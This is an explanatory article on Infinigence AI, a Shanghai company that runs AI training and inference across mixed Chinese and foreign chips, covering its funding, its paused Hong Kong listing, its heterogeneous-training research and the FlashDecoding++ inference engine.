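# Infinigence AI: running AI models across mixed Chinese and foreign chips

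## The company: founders, investors and business

Infinigence AI (无问芯穹, Wuwen Xinqiong) is a Chinese company that writes software for training and running AI models on chips from different makers, and sells computing services that use this software. Wang Yu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded it in May 2023 with several of his former students. By October 2026 it had raised 4.3 billion yuan from investors and had reportedly applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. It reportedly suspended the listing in late November.

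### Many models, many chips

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Chinese alternatives include Huawei's Ascend line and Moore Threads' GPUs. Training is the long computation that uses large amounts of data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and inference providers usually bill by the token.

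Each chip maker supplies its own programming tools and its own tuned routines for operations such as multiplying matrices. A program that calls routines from Nvidia's CUDA platform will not run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which use a separate platform called CANN. An engineer has to replace the low-level parts, check that the results still agree, and then tune the new version, because a straight port tends to leave much of the chip idle. Developers who buy only Nvidia chips avoid this work, but many Chinese developers cannot, partly because US export controls limit what Nvidia may sell them. According to *再融23亿元！清华系独角兽，刷新国内AI Infra赛道融资纪录*, an October 2026 article in Securities Times (证券时报), China now has a mix of Nvidia, AMD, Ascend and Moore Threads systems, and some of that capacity stands idle because adapting software to it costs so much.

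Infinigence calls this the "M×N" problem, for M models and N kinds of chip. If every pairing needs its own engineering work, 100 models and 16 kinds of chip require 1,600 jobs. With a common layer, each model and each chip connects to the layer once, which requires 116 jobs. The real saving is smaller, because most large language models share the same few building blocks and work on one carries over to the next. The fastest code also depends on the details of the chip, so someone still has to write it for each one. Zhidongxi (智东西, 2026) reports in *累计43亿！国内最大AI Infra融资诞生，无问芯穹C轮拿下23亿* that the company can adapt its software to a new chip in two working days and has cut the cost of adapting to Chinese chips by more than 70 percent. The profile is promotional in tone and doesn't specify whether "adapted" means that a model merely runs on the new chip or that it runs at a good share of the chip's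 speed.

Two months after the founding, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023, Wang said he wanted the platform to cut the costs of inference, fine-tuning (further training that fits a model to a task) and labour by more than ten times each, according to the technology outlet TMTPOST. Xia Lixue, the chief executive, later compared the platform to Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace, in China Daily's *Seamless application of computing power* (2025). Customers use the platform to find suitable computing power, and owners of scattered capacity use it to find buyers.

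### Founders and the Tsinghua group

The four people who lead the company all come from Tsinghua's Department of Electronic Engineering. Wang headed the department when he started the company. Xia earned his bachelor's degree and doctorate there, then worked on user-growth products at Alibaba Cloud. Dai Guohao, co-founder and chief scientist, is also an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so the company describes itself as a spin-out of both universities. Li Boxun, the chief technology officer, was a director of algorithms at Megvii, a Chinese company known for face recognition.

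Zhidongxi traces their shared expertise to Wang's research group, NICS-EFC, the energy-efficient computing group of Tsinghua's nanoscale integrated circuits and systems laboratory. Since 2008 the group has worked on hardware-software co-design, which means adapting the algorithm and the chip to each other instead of treating one as fixed, as is usual. In 2016 Wang and his students founded an earlier company based on this work, the AI chip company DeePhi Tech. The American chip maker Xilinx bought it in 2018, and AMD later bought Xilinx.

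Both companies acquired university inventions in exchange for shares. Tsinghua University (清华大学, 2026) described its arrangement with Infinigence as "license first, take equity later". In December 2023 the university granted the company an ordinary licence to some of its patents for 3 million yuan. In March 2025 it transferred the technology to the company in exchange for shares, at a value of 99.9 million yuan. By then Wang's team had filed more than 40 patent applications on the technology and received more than 20 patents. Licensing first suited a young company in a fast-moving field because it could start work before agreeing on what the patents were worth.

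Tsinghua is in Beijing, but Infinigence is based in Shanghai, and that location later affected its funding. Tsinghua names its partner in the transfer as Shanghai Infinigence Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd. (上海无问芯穹智能科技有限公司). The company kept Shanghai in its name when it became a joint-stock company in March 2026, a usual step before a listing. China Daily's *Infinigence AI launches full-scale AI efficiency enhancement plan* (2025) also calls it Shanghai-based.

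### Funding

Infinigence did not disclose the size of its first funding rounds. TMTPOST counted three by December 2023, with Sequoia China as the lead investor, while the finance newsletter LiveReport (活報告) counted two, a seed and an angel round. *China's Infinigence AI Bags USD70.2 Million in Series A Fundraiser* (Zhang, 2024) dates them to May and November 2023, but Securities Times puts the angel round in September. The later rounds are better documented, in *Infinigence AI Raises 500 Million Yuan to Expand Heterogeneous Computing Platform* (Caixin, 2025) and *China's Infinigence AI Raises USD102.9 Million in New Funding Round* (Xu, 2026).

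| Date | Amount (yuan) | Lead investors | Reported total (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, two or three rounds | Undisclosed | Sequoia China | Undisclosed | TMTPOST |
| September 2024 (Series A) | Nearly 500 million | Social Security Fund Zhongguancun fund, Qiming Venture Partners, Hongtai | Almost 1 billion | Zhang |
| November 2025 (Series A+) | Nearly 500 million | Zhuhai Technology Group, Futeng Capital | About 1.5 billion | Caixin |
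| May 2026 | Over 700 million | Hangzhou Gaoxin Jintou, Grand Mount Capital | Over 2.2 billion | Xu |
| October 2026 (Series C) | 2.3 billion | None named | 4.3 billion | Securities Times |

The 2024 total implies that the undisclosed rounds raised roughly 500 million yuan. May 2026 is when the round was announced. It had closed months earlier, according to Qing Yun (青云, 2026), in *无问芯穹宣布完成超7亿融资,并首次提出AI生产力公式*.

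The more than 2.2 billion yuan reported in May and the 2.3 billion added in October make more than 4.5 billion, which is at least 200 million, or about 5 percent, above the total of 4.3 billion that the company announced in October. Neither Securities Times nor TechNode's *AI infrastructure provider Infinigence AI raises RMB 2.3 billion* (2026) explains the difference. The October total leaves about 2 billion for everything raised earlier. Loose rounding could account for that, since two of the earlier figures are given as "nearly" and "almost", but the May total would then have been too high. The company may also have counted some of the same money in both rounds.

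It is also unclear who invested in the October round. Ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), in *无问芯穹完成23亿元C轮融资，累计融资43亿元创AI Infra赛道纪录*, lists Sequoia China, Baidu and Tencent among the investors in "this round". Securities Times gives much the same list, but describes it as the company's investors since its founding. Securities Times is more likely to be right, because Zhidongxi also presents its longer version of the list as covering all the rounds.

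Three kinds of investor hold shares:

- **State investors** include Hangzhou Gaoxin Jintou, Zhuhai Technology Group, Xuhui Capital (Xuhui is a district of Shanghai), Futeng Capital, and a fund that invests money from China's national social security fund and has Legend Capital as its manager.
- **Industrial investors** include Tencent, Baidu, Lenovo, Xiaomi and the model developer Zhipu AI. Chindata, a data-centre operator, joined in the round announced in May 2026.
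- **Financial investors** include Sequoia China, Qiming Venture Partners, Shunwei Capital and Hongtai. In September 2024 a Sequoia company was still the largest outside shareholder, according to LiveReport.

Venture funds and technology companies dominated the 2023 rounds. State money grew from 2024 on, and state investors led or co-led both the November 2025 round and the one after it. Among the industrial investors, Zhipu and Lenovo are also customers, while Baidu runs a cloud business that competes with Infinigence.

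### The Hong Kong listing

In early October 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Infinigence had confidentially applied for a listing in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), in *新股IPO丨無問芯穹據悉籌備最快明年上半年赴港上市*, relayed that the company hoped to raise several hundred million US dollars and to list in the first half of 2027 at the earliest. One source put its pre-listing valuation at 14.3 billion yuan, about 2.1 billion dollars at the exchange rate Xu used in May, and the total raised at 4.3 billion yuan. The valuation therefore probably includes the money raised in October, in which case the investors in that round bought about 16 percent of the company. A spokesperson for Infinigence declined to comment.

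On 24 November the Communist Party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, for suspected serious violations of discipline and law. Ten days later Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that Infinigence and StepFun, a Shanghai model developer, had suspended their listing plans soon after the announcement. *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (Lianhe Zaobao 联合早报, 2026) relays the report's background on Chen, who was president of Tsinghua before he entered politics. He backed start-ups by Tsinghua alumni so actively that local investors nicknamed him "President Chen". China's securities regulator is now reviewing technology investments linked to him, including those of the $2.2 billion Shanghai Future Industries Fund.

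Infinigence's known link to the review is through a shareholder. Government records show that Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, the city's main state investor, supported both companies, and the Future Industries Fund belongs to the same group. Futeng Capital, which co-led Infinigence's November 2025 round, also appears to belong to the group, because Qing Yun lists it under the state investor's name. Lianhe Zaobao does not report that the Future Industries Fund itself holds shares in Infinigence.

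Nobody has publicly accused the company of anything. *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report, which said that Reuters had not established wrongdoing by any company it named and that Infinigence did not respond to its questions. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told Reuters that such scrutiny is an ordinary business risk in China, because when an official falls from power, investigators examine every large project he had a part in. Some of Reuters' sources also expected investment delays to ease once Shanghai has a new party secretary. A suspension is therefore weak evidence about the company itself, but it delays the prospectus, which would have contained the first full accounts.

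### How the company earns money

Infinigence uses its software to connect accelerators in dozens of facilities owned by others, and sells access to these accelerators. It owns no large data centres itself. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, it presented its three lines of business under the slogan "shop in front, factory behind, one centre".

Infinigence's main business is a platform that pools scattered computing capacity, assigns work to it, and lets customers train or run models on it. In October 2026 the company put the platform's capacity at 37,000 petaflops (P in Chinese sources) across 16 types of chip. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. Eleven months earlier, an AI-generated summary on Caixin's site gave a figure of more than 25,000 petaflops, in 53 data centres in 26 cities. Neither figure comes with a number format, and without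 one they mean little, because many accelerators do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Both figures also describe the capacity the platform can reach, not how much of it customers use at any time.

Infinigence's model service hosts more than a hundred models, and customers pay for what they use. The company says the service's daily token volume grew 40-fold between December 2025 and July 2026, but it did not publish the volume for either month. China's total daily volume rose from about 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, so a service that grew 40-fold in seven months was gaining share quickly or had started very small.

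Infinigence sells finished systems to particular industries. Zhidongxi's examples are a tool for making 3D games, built with the model developer VAST, and an AI assistant for law firms. Infinigence and an energy company are exploring software that predicts how much power AI data centres will use. Customers across Infinigence's whole business include Zhipu, Lenovo, the car maker Li Auto, and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

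Infinigence has often relabelled its products. In 2024 it sold a cloud platform named Infini-AI, with one part for developers and another for hosted models. In 2025 it offered an AI cloud, a computing platform for data centres and a package for devices. The 2026 lineup has no separate line for devices.

Infinigence presents itself as a neutral company that makes neither chips nor models, so chip makers and model developers can deal with it without helping a rival. Zhidongxi contrasts this with the large clouds, which mainly serve their own corporate groups, and with chip makers' platforms, which tie customers to one kind of hardware. However, TMTPOST reported in 2023 that Infinigence was developing its own large model, Infini-Megrez, and Tsinghua lists a processor design for running models on devices among the company's main products. The design is not a chip on sale, and the model does not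 seem to be a large part of the business, so "neither chips nor models" describes where the revenue is meant to come from better than it describes everything the company has made.

Infinigence has published no accounts, so its revenue is known only roughly. Tsinghua, in a document describing the company as a successful technology transfer, put 2024 revenue at more than 85 million yuan and expected about 300 million for 2025. These figures are unaudited, and a later version of the document omits them. If the 2025 estimate was right, the valuation of 14.3 billion yuan is nearly 48 times that year's revenue, a price based on expected growth.

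Among American companies that sell inference, Fireworks AI is valued at 17.5 billion dollars, about eight times as much as Infinigence, Baseten at 13 billion, and Together AI at 8.3 billion, about four times as much as Infinigence. Zhidongxi uses these valuations to argue that Infinigence's shares are cheap, but it compares them with the 4.3 billion yuan Infinigence has raised rather than with its valuation. It also gives no revenue or profit for any of the companies, and both are needed to judge whether the shares are cheap. SiliconFlow, the nearest Chinese comparison, raised almost 2.9 billion yuan in 2026, according to Securities Times, so Infinigence is not the only such company attracting investors.

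An operator's profit depends on the difference between what it pays for computing and what it earns from selling tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accelerator costs 10 yuan an hour and produces 10 million tokens an hour, which sell at 1.2 yuan per million. The operator earns 12 yuan an hour in revenue and 2 yuan in profit. If better software produces a quarter more tokens from the same chip, revenue rises to 15 yuan and profit to 5 yuan. If competition then cuts the token price by a fifth, profit falls back to 2 yuan and customers get the whole benefit of the better software. An operator with no data centres avoids the debt that comes with building them, but it has to get capacity from others, and neither Securities Times nor Zhidongxi gives the terms on which Infinigence does so. If it pays for accelerators even when they are idle, a fall in demand would hurt it in much the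 same way as it would hurt an owner.

Token prices are falling. Securities Times likens selling tokens to selling water or electricity and warns that a price war may squeeze margins. It also reports that three large clouds, Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu AI Cloud, handle nearly 90 percent of the calls to large models on China's public clouds. These companies can buy accelerators in bulk and sell tokens at a loss for a while. Infinigence can't do either on the same scale, so it has to get more work out of each chip than they do or use chips that they leave idle.

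## Training one model on chips from different makers

A platform with 16 kinds of chip can run each job on just one kind. Training a single model on several kinds at once is harder, because the chips have to exchange results continually and fast chips have to wait for results from slow ones. *HETHUB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Infinigence does it. The company wrote the paper with Tsinghua, two other universities and China Mobile's research institute.

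In the paper's example, a developer needs 900 Nvidia H100s for more than ten months to train a 70-billion-parameter model, but can get only 500, plus 400 Huawei accelerators and 700 from AMD. At the peak speeds given in the paper, the three groups total 896 petaflops, compared with 900 petaflops for 900 H100s. The mixed cluster could nearly match the 900 H100s if it used the same share of its peak speed.

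### Porting the operators

The developer first has to port the model's operators to each type of chip. Operators are the model's basic computations, such as matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each token to others in the text).

Tuning can then make an operator several times faster. *ForgeKernel 实现零帧起手写算子* (Yang 杨亮, 2026) reports a public test of ForgeKernel, an AI agent that writes operators. The agent wrote an attention operator for Nvidia's B200, starting from a mathematical definition. The early versions were correct but took 1,834 microseconds, compared with 518 for the version DeepSeek's engineers wrote by hand. After 22.5 hours of revisions, the agent had cut the time to 472 microseconds.

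Other companies now report shorter porting times than Infinigence's two working days. *SZ-developed AI tool adapts large model to Huawei chip in 38 minutes* (Wei, 2026) reports that an agent named KernelCAT got a DeepSeek model running on Huawei's Ascend platform in 38 minutes, a job that its developers say used to take weeks or months. That test covered only inference, and training also needs operators for the backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters. Still, ForgeKernel topped Huawei's rankings for three Ascend products in October 2026, and its developers have open-sourced it, so fast porting may not distinguish Infinigence for long.

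### Moving data between the chips

Accelerators exchange data through a communication library. Each maker's library, such as Nvidia's NCCL or AMD's RCCL, normally works only with that maker's chips. Infinigence built its own library, ICCL, on top of Gloo, an open-source library from Facebook. ICCL has two routes for exchanging data.

The easiest way to move data between chips from different makers is through the CPU, the server's general-purpose processor. The sending server copies the data from its accelerator to the CPU's memory and sends it over the network to the other server, which copies it into its own accelerator. Every server has a CPU, so adding a new type of chip takes little work, but the extra copies take time. In *HetCCL*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that a 2-gigabyte transfer took more than 3.8 times as long through CPU memory as within the accelerators' own memory.

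The fast route uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data directly from one accelerator's memory to another's. Xu and colleagues defined a common set of data types and commands for this, which each chip maker has to support, so the fast route depends on cooperation between competing companies. Their main tests probably used the slow route, since they list 200-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, between servers with the same chip, but only 25-gigabit Ethernet between servers with different chips.

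Other groups, including Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, also began with transfers through the CPU and then added direct ones.

HetCCL, a library that a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in May 2026, needs less help from chip makers. It relies on basic functions they already provide, such as copying memory and starting a network transfer, so they don't have to adopt a new protocol. The CPU issues the commands, but the data never passes through the CPU's memory.

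Wang and colleagues report that HetCCL achieves 17 to 19 times Gloo's bandwidth between different chips. They report just over six times Gloo's bandwidth for sending data from one accelerator to another, which matters most in Infinigence's method. HetCCL shortened training steps by much less, 9.1 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 16.9 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one, because the chips spent most of their time calculating. These results compare HetCCL with Gloo, so they don't show that it is faster than ICCL's direct route.

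### Splitting the model

Developers combine several ways of dividing a training job. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After each step, the groups average their gradients, the numbers used to correct the parameters. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators share the arithmetic of one layer, so they must combine partial results inside every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its output to the next group.

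Pipeline parallelism suits slow links because each stage sends only its output. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, so at 2 bytes per number, its output for a 4,096-token text is about 67 megabytes. Sending that takes about 28 milliseconds over the Ethernet link at its real speed of 18 to 20 gigabits a second, and about 3 milliseconds over InfiniBand. The gradients for the whole model, also at 2 bytes each, come to 140 gigabytes.

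Another disadvantage of data and tensor parallelism is that the chips have to add numbers as well as move them, and each maker has its own code for the addition. HetCCL reached 86 to 98 percent of the slower maker's own speed in an operation that only moves data, but at most 71 percent in one that also adds. Infinigence therefore keeps tensor parallelism inside a server and data parallelism among servers with the same chip, so only the pipeline crosses between different types of chip.

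HETHUB must then decide how many layers to give each stage. It measures how fast each type of chip runs each kind of layer on a small cluster, along with memory and link speeds, and uses these measurements to simulate the full cluster, where testing plans would waste a lot of expensive computing time. The planner may cut the model into unequal stages, but it divides the work within each stage equally because the chips there are identical. The simulator estimates each plan's time per training step and peak memory use, and the planner keeps the plan with the shortest predicted time.

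The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers. Xu and colleagues compared ten equal stages of 8 layers with twelve unequal stages, of 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7 layers. A pipeline can go no faster than its slowest stage. Suppose that the cluster has 120 accelerators:

- With ten stages, each stage has 12 accelerators for 8 layers, or 0.67 layers per accelerator.
- With twelve stages, each stage has 10 accelerators, so the load is 0.6 layers per accelerator in the 6-layer stages and 0.7 in the others.

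If all the chips were equally fast, the twelve-stage plan would be 5 percent slower than the ten-stage plan. But if the 6-layer stages run on slow chips and the other chips are at least a sixth faster, each step takes 10 percent less time than with ten stages. This calculation only illustrates the principle, because the paper doesn't state which stages ran on which chips. In the tests, the unequal plan raised useful speed by 9.4 to 10.3 percent.

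Unequal stages helped more in a test with 128 AMD accelerators and 640 of an unnamed "accelerator A", where they cut the time by 18.7 percent, from 507.3 to 412.49 milliseconds. The AMD chips were nearly twice as fast as chip A, so equal stages would have left them idle much of the time.

Planning gets much harder as clusters and techniques multiply. In *TANGRAM*, Tao, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) calculated that adding a second type of GPU multiplies the number of possible plans by about 10 trillion for a 40-layer model on 512 GPUs. Planners for mixed clusters keep the problem manageable by leaving out some techniques. HETHUB's planner, for example, doesn't cover expert parallelism, a way of distributing mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Infinigence has probably extended its software since, because Zhidongxi reports that the software trains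 trillion-parameter models of this kind with 41 to 75 percent higher throughput than mainstream open-source frameworks. The article doesn't name the frameworks or the chips.

Tangram, published in June 2026 by Tao and colleagues at Imperial College London, groups similar GPUs into "islands". It plans each island with an existing planner for uniform clusters, which supports more techniques than planners for mixed clusters do, and then joins the islands in a pipeline. It leaves out any island that would slow the whole pipeline too much. Tangram trained models up to 2.3 times as fast as Metis and Sailor, two planners for mixed clusters. The team tested it on 16 to 32 Nvidia GPUs of different generations, so it didn't have to handle communication between chips from different makers.

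### The 97.6 percent claim

Infinigence's best-known training result is a "4+2" run in 2024. According to Zhidongxi, the company trained a 70-billion-parameter model on chips from four Chinese brands (Huawei Ascend, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads) and two foreign ones (AMD and Nvidia), with a "computing utilisation" of 97.6 percent. Zhidongxi doesn't define the term.

The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. A chip with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second that does 120 trillion useful ones has an MFU of 40 percent. The highest MFU that Xu and colleagues report is 56.4 percent, for Nvidia chips on their own, so 97.6 percent can't plausibly be an MFU. The closest figures in the paper compare the MFU of a mixed cluster with a calculated ceiling:

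| Mixed cluster | MFU of each chip alone | Calculated ceiling | Measured MFU | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and chip A, 2 servers | 56.4% and 45.3% | 50.85% | 49.60% | 97.54% |
| AMD and chip B, 2 servers | 38.9% and 28.8% | 33.85% | 31.50% | 93.05% |
| AMD and chip C, 120 servers | 38.9% and 35.3% | 35.90% | 35.00% | 97.49% |

In the first two rows, the ceiling is a plain average of the separate MFUs. In the third, it matches an average weighted for five chip Cs to every AMD chip. Chip C is probably Huawei's Ascend, because the paper lists its communication library as HCCL, which is Huawei's.

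Averaging MFUs this way gives the true ceiling only if the chips have the same peak speed. Otherwise the chip with the higher peak should count for more, because it supplies more of the cluster's total speed. For example, if the Nvidia chip's peak were twice chip A's, the ceiling would be (2 × 56.4 + 45.3) / 3, or 52.7 percent, and the mixed cluster would have reached 94 percent of it. For AMD and chip C the correction is small because their MFUs are close.

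The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the 97.49 percent to the cluster of 768 AMD and chip A accelerators. The results section lists 91.75 percent for that cluster. This figure is sounder because it compares useful operations per second and doesn't depend on peak speeds. Alone, each AMD chip performed 93.81 trillion useful operations a second and each chip A performed 48.08 trillion. The cluster has five chip As for every AMD chip, which gives an average of 55.7 trillion per chip, and the mixed cluster reached 51.11 trillion.

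Even this figure overstates how well the mixing worked, because most of the chips were slow ones. If every AMD chip had run only as fast as a chip A, the cluster would still have reached 86 percent of the ceiling. By these figures, Infinigence's software captured only about 40 percent of the AMD chips' extra speed. The mixed run was still worthwhile for a job that needed all the chips, since adding the 128 AMD chips to the 640 chip As raised total speed by about 28 percent. Two separate jobs, one on each type of chip, would have done about 9 percent more work in total than the mixed run.

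None of this confirms the 97.6 percent figure. The two nearest ratios both round to 97.5 percent and come from clusters with two types of chip, not six. Infinigence doesn't appear to have published a test behind the press figure. "4+2" may also describe pairs drawn from six kinds of chip rather than one run on all six, since Xu and colleagues write of "six combinations" and tested only pairs. Most likely, 97.6 percent is another ratio to a calculated ceiling. If so, it shows how little speed was lost by mixing chips, not how well the chips ran to begin with.

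### Idle chips, slow links and rounding

Every pipeline has some idle time, because the last stage must wait for the first batch to reach it and the first stage finishes early. With 12 stages and 100 small batches per step, each stage is idle for 11 of 111 time slots, or about 10 percent. Mixed chips add to the idle time because the planner can move only whole layers between stages. In a stage of 6 or 7 layers, one layer is about 15 percent of the work, so the planner can rarely balance the stages perfectly.

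In HetCCL's tests, two servers with Nvidia chips and two with another maker's together trained an 8-billion-parameter model 56 percent faster than the Nvidia pair alone and 64 percent faster than the other pair alone. The two pairs working separately would have done about 25 percent more training in total, which gives a rough idea of how much speed is lost by combining them.

Links become a bigger problem as a cluster grows. When Xu and colleagues added servers without enlarging the model, speed per accelerator fell because each server had less to calculate and more to communicate.

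Numerical differences are harder to detect because they don't stop the run. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding two 4s to 1,000 one at a time gives 1,000, because each sum of 1,004 rounds back down. Adding the 4s together first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders and sometimes at different precision. Over many thousands of steps, these differences may cancel out, or they may make the model worse than one trained on a single type of chip.

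Xu and colleagues name accuracy as one of three challenges of mixed training, but they address only the other two, and their tests measure speed rather than the quality of the trained model. Their layout should help somewhat with accuracy, since all copies of a given layer run on the same type of chip. Engineers can also compare operators directly, and DeepLink's *多训练芯片通用框架(ditorch)* documents a toolkit for Chinese chips that records an operator's real inputs and outputs during training and checks their precision. A convincing test of a mixed run would also train the same model on one type of chip and compare the results.

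### Training across distant data centres

Infinigence has since extended mixed training to clusters in different places. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (周俊, 孙远, 2025) explain in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* that a model with trillions of parameters may need 10,000 or even 100,000 accelerators, and that it is hard to find the power and facilities for so many at one site. Infinigence also has its own reason to train across sites, since the accelerators on its platform are in many separate facilities.

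*无问芯穹发布Agentic Infra“前店后厂一中心”战略布局 涵盖三大体系* (Ifeng Tech 凤凰网科技, 2026) lists three results that the company announced in July 2026. With China Telecom, it trained a model on clusters in Shenzhen and in Hami, Xinjiang, more than 4,000 kilometres apart, and "improved performance by 165 percent". Linking four clusters with different generations and models of GPU to train a model of nearly 10 billion parameters improved it by 41 percent. Combining a private cluster with a public cloud improved it by 68 percent.

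Pipeline parallelism can tolerate a distance of 4,000 kilometres. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, less than the 28 milliseconds that a 67-megabyte transfer takes over HETHUB's Ethernet link, and the pipeline can work on other batches during the delay. Tensor parallelism couldn't work at this distance because one exchange in each of 80 layers would add 1.6 seconds to every pass through the model.

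Neither Ifeng Tech nor Zhidongxi gives a baseline for any of the three percentages, so it is unclear what they mean. If the 165 percent gain is relative to one cluster alone, the pair did 2.65 times as much work as that cluster, which is possible if the second cluster was larger. If it is relative to an earlier, slower method of linking the same two clusters, it shows that the software improved, but not that linking them was worthwhile. The 41 percent gain also depends on its baseline. If that is the best of the four clusters, 41 percent would be a small gain from adding three more, unless those were much weaker.

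The company also ran reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, across regions for a week without interruption, according to Leiphone's *无问芯穹夏立雪：企业遇到Token「刺客」，让我们决定「开店、建中心」* (雷峰网, 2026). The company wants to extend this to more than 100,000 accelerators. Reinforcement learning is a good candidate for distant clusters because much of the work is generating attempts, which each cluster can do on its own.

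Developers with enough chips of one type don't need to mix types. China Telecom, Infinigence's partner in the Hami–Shenzhen run, trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips and released it in November 2026 with a 32-page technical report, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (QbitAI 量子位, 2026). By comparison, the largest mixed cluster in HETHUB had 120 servers, or 960 accelerators if each held eight, as in the paper's other clusters.

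## Running trained models at lower cost, from data centres to devices

A developer trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. Infinigence has tried to lower that cost by using faster software on existing chips, dividing the work between clusters, and using other hardware and smaller models.

### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. Prefill largely determines the time to first token, which is how long the user waits for the answer to start, and decode determines how fast the rest appears. In both phases, the model saves intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache so it doesn't have to recompute them.

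A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that prefill uses each fetch for all the tokens in the prompt, while decode repeats the fetch for every new token.

The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, for example, takes up 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. Nvidia's A100 can read 1,935 gigabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, about two operations per parameter, takes only 0.045 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 312 trillion operations a second. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time during decode for a single user. In prefill with a 1,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes 45 milliseconds while reading the parameters still takes 7, so arithmetic limits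 the speed.

Operators reduce the waste by batching, which produces the next token for many users with one read of the parameters. But each user needs a separate KV cache. In this model the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 2.1 gigabytes for a 4,096-token conversation. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for about 30 such conversations. One decode step for all 30 takes about 40 milliseconds of memory reads and little more than 1 millisecond of arithmetic. Batching raises output about sixfold, but memory reads still limit the speed.

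### Faster software on the same chips

Infinigence's best-known work on inference software is FlashDecoding++, an engine that combines three techniques. Hong, Dai and colleagues described it in a 2023 paper and presented it at the MLSys conference in 2024.

The first speeds up softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into weights that add up to 1. For a score x, the weight is e^x divided by the sum of e^x over all the scores. When x is large, e^x would overflow the computer's number format, so programs first subtract the largest score from every score. To work in parallel, they split a long row of scores into parts, each with its own largest score. If one part contains 4 and 5 and another contains 6 and 7, the program subtracts 5 from the scores in the first part and 7 from those in the second. It must then multiply the first part's results by e^(5−7) to put both on the same scale.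 On an A100 with a 1,024-token input, these corrections took 18.8 percent of the attention time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The subtracted number cancels out in the division, so any number gives the same weights as long as nothing overflows or shrinks to zero. FlashDecoding++ uses one fixed number for all parts, which removes the corrections. This works for Llama 2 because more than 99.99 percent of its scores fell between −16.8 and 6.5. When a score falls outside the safe range, the engine recalculates the row the old way, which happened in 0.45 percent of cases on average. Scores in another model, OPT-6.7B, ranged from about −497 to 364, so Hong and colleagues didn't use the technique for it.

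The second technique speeds up calculations with flat matrices. With eight users in a batch, decode multiplies a matrix of only eight rows by the model's parameters. Standard libraries padded the matrix with zeros to 64 rows, so seven-eighths of the arithmetic was wasted. FlashDecoding++ pads only to eight rows. For wide matrices, it also loads the next block of data while it calculates with the current one. The technique was on average 7 percent faster than Nvidia's cuBLAS library on an A100 and 17 percent faster on an RTX 3090, with a maximum of 52 percent. The small average gain is expected, since reducing arithmetic can't help much when memory traffic limits speed.

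The third technique chooses a computing routine by the shape of the input. On an A100 serving one user, the routine for Nvidia's specialised matrix units ran at 82 percent of the speed of the general-purpose routine. With four users, the specialised routine was about twice as fast as the general-purpose one. A given model has four shapes of parameter matrix, so the engine can time the routines for each shape beforehand and look up the fastest during use. This was up to 29 percent faster than using one routine throughout.

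The most quoted result, a speed-up of up to 4.86 times, is a comparison with the Hugging Face library, which many developers use for convenience rather than speed. Compared with engines built for speed, decoding on two Nvidia GPUs was on average 1.13 times as fast as TensorRT-LLM, 1.24 times as fast as vLLM and 1.44 times as fast as DeepSpeed. If cost is proportional to decoding time, these gains cut the cost of a decoded token by 12 to 31 percent. Prefill speed rose by only 5 to 9 percent. The abstract also claims an average speed-up of 1.37 times over "state-of-the-art LLM inference engines", but the results section gives that figure for only one engine, FlashDecoding, on the A100.

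The tests used models of 6 to 13 billion parameters and batches of at most eight, while a busy commercial service would use larger batches. The gain was larger on AMD's MI210, where the engine ran at 1.86 times vLLM's speed. This is probably because developers had spent less effort tuning vLLM for AMD chips. The result supports Infinigence's case for working on less popular hardware. AMD promotes the engine on its website.

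*A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024), from the same research group, sorts methods by whether they change the data, the model or the system that runs it. FlashDecoding++ is a system-level method, so it leaves the model unchanged.

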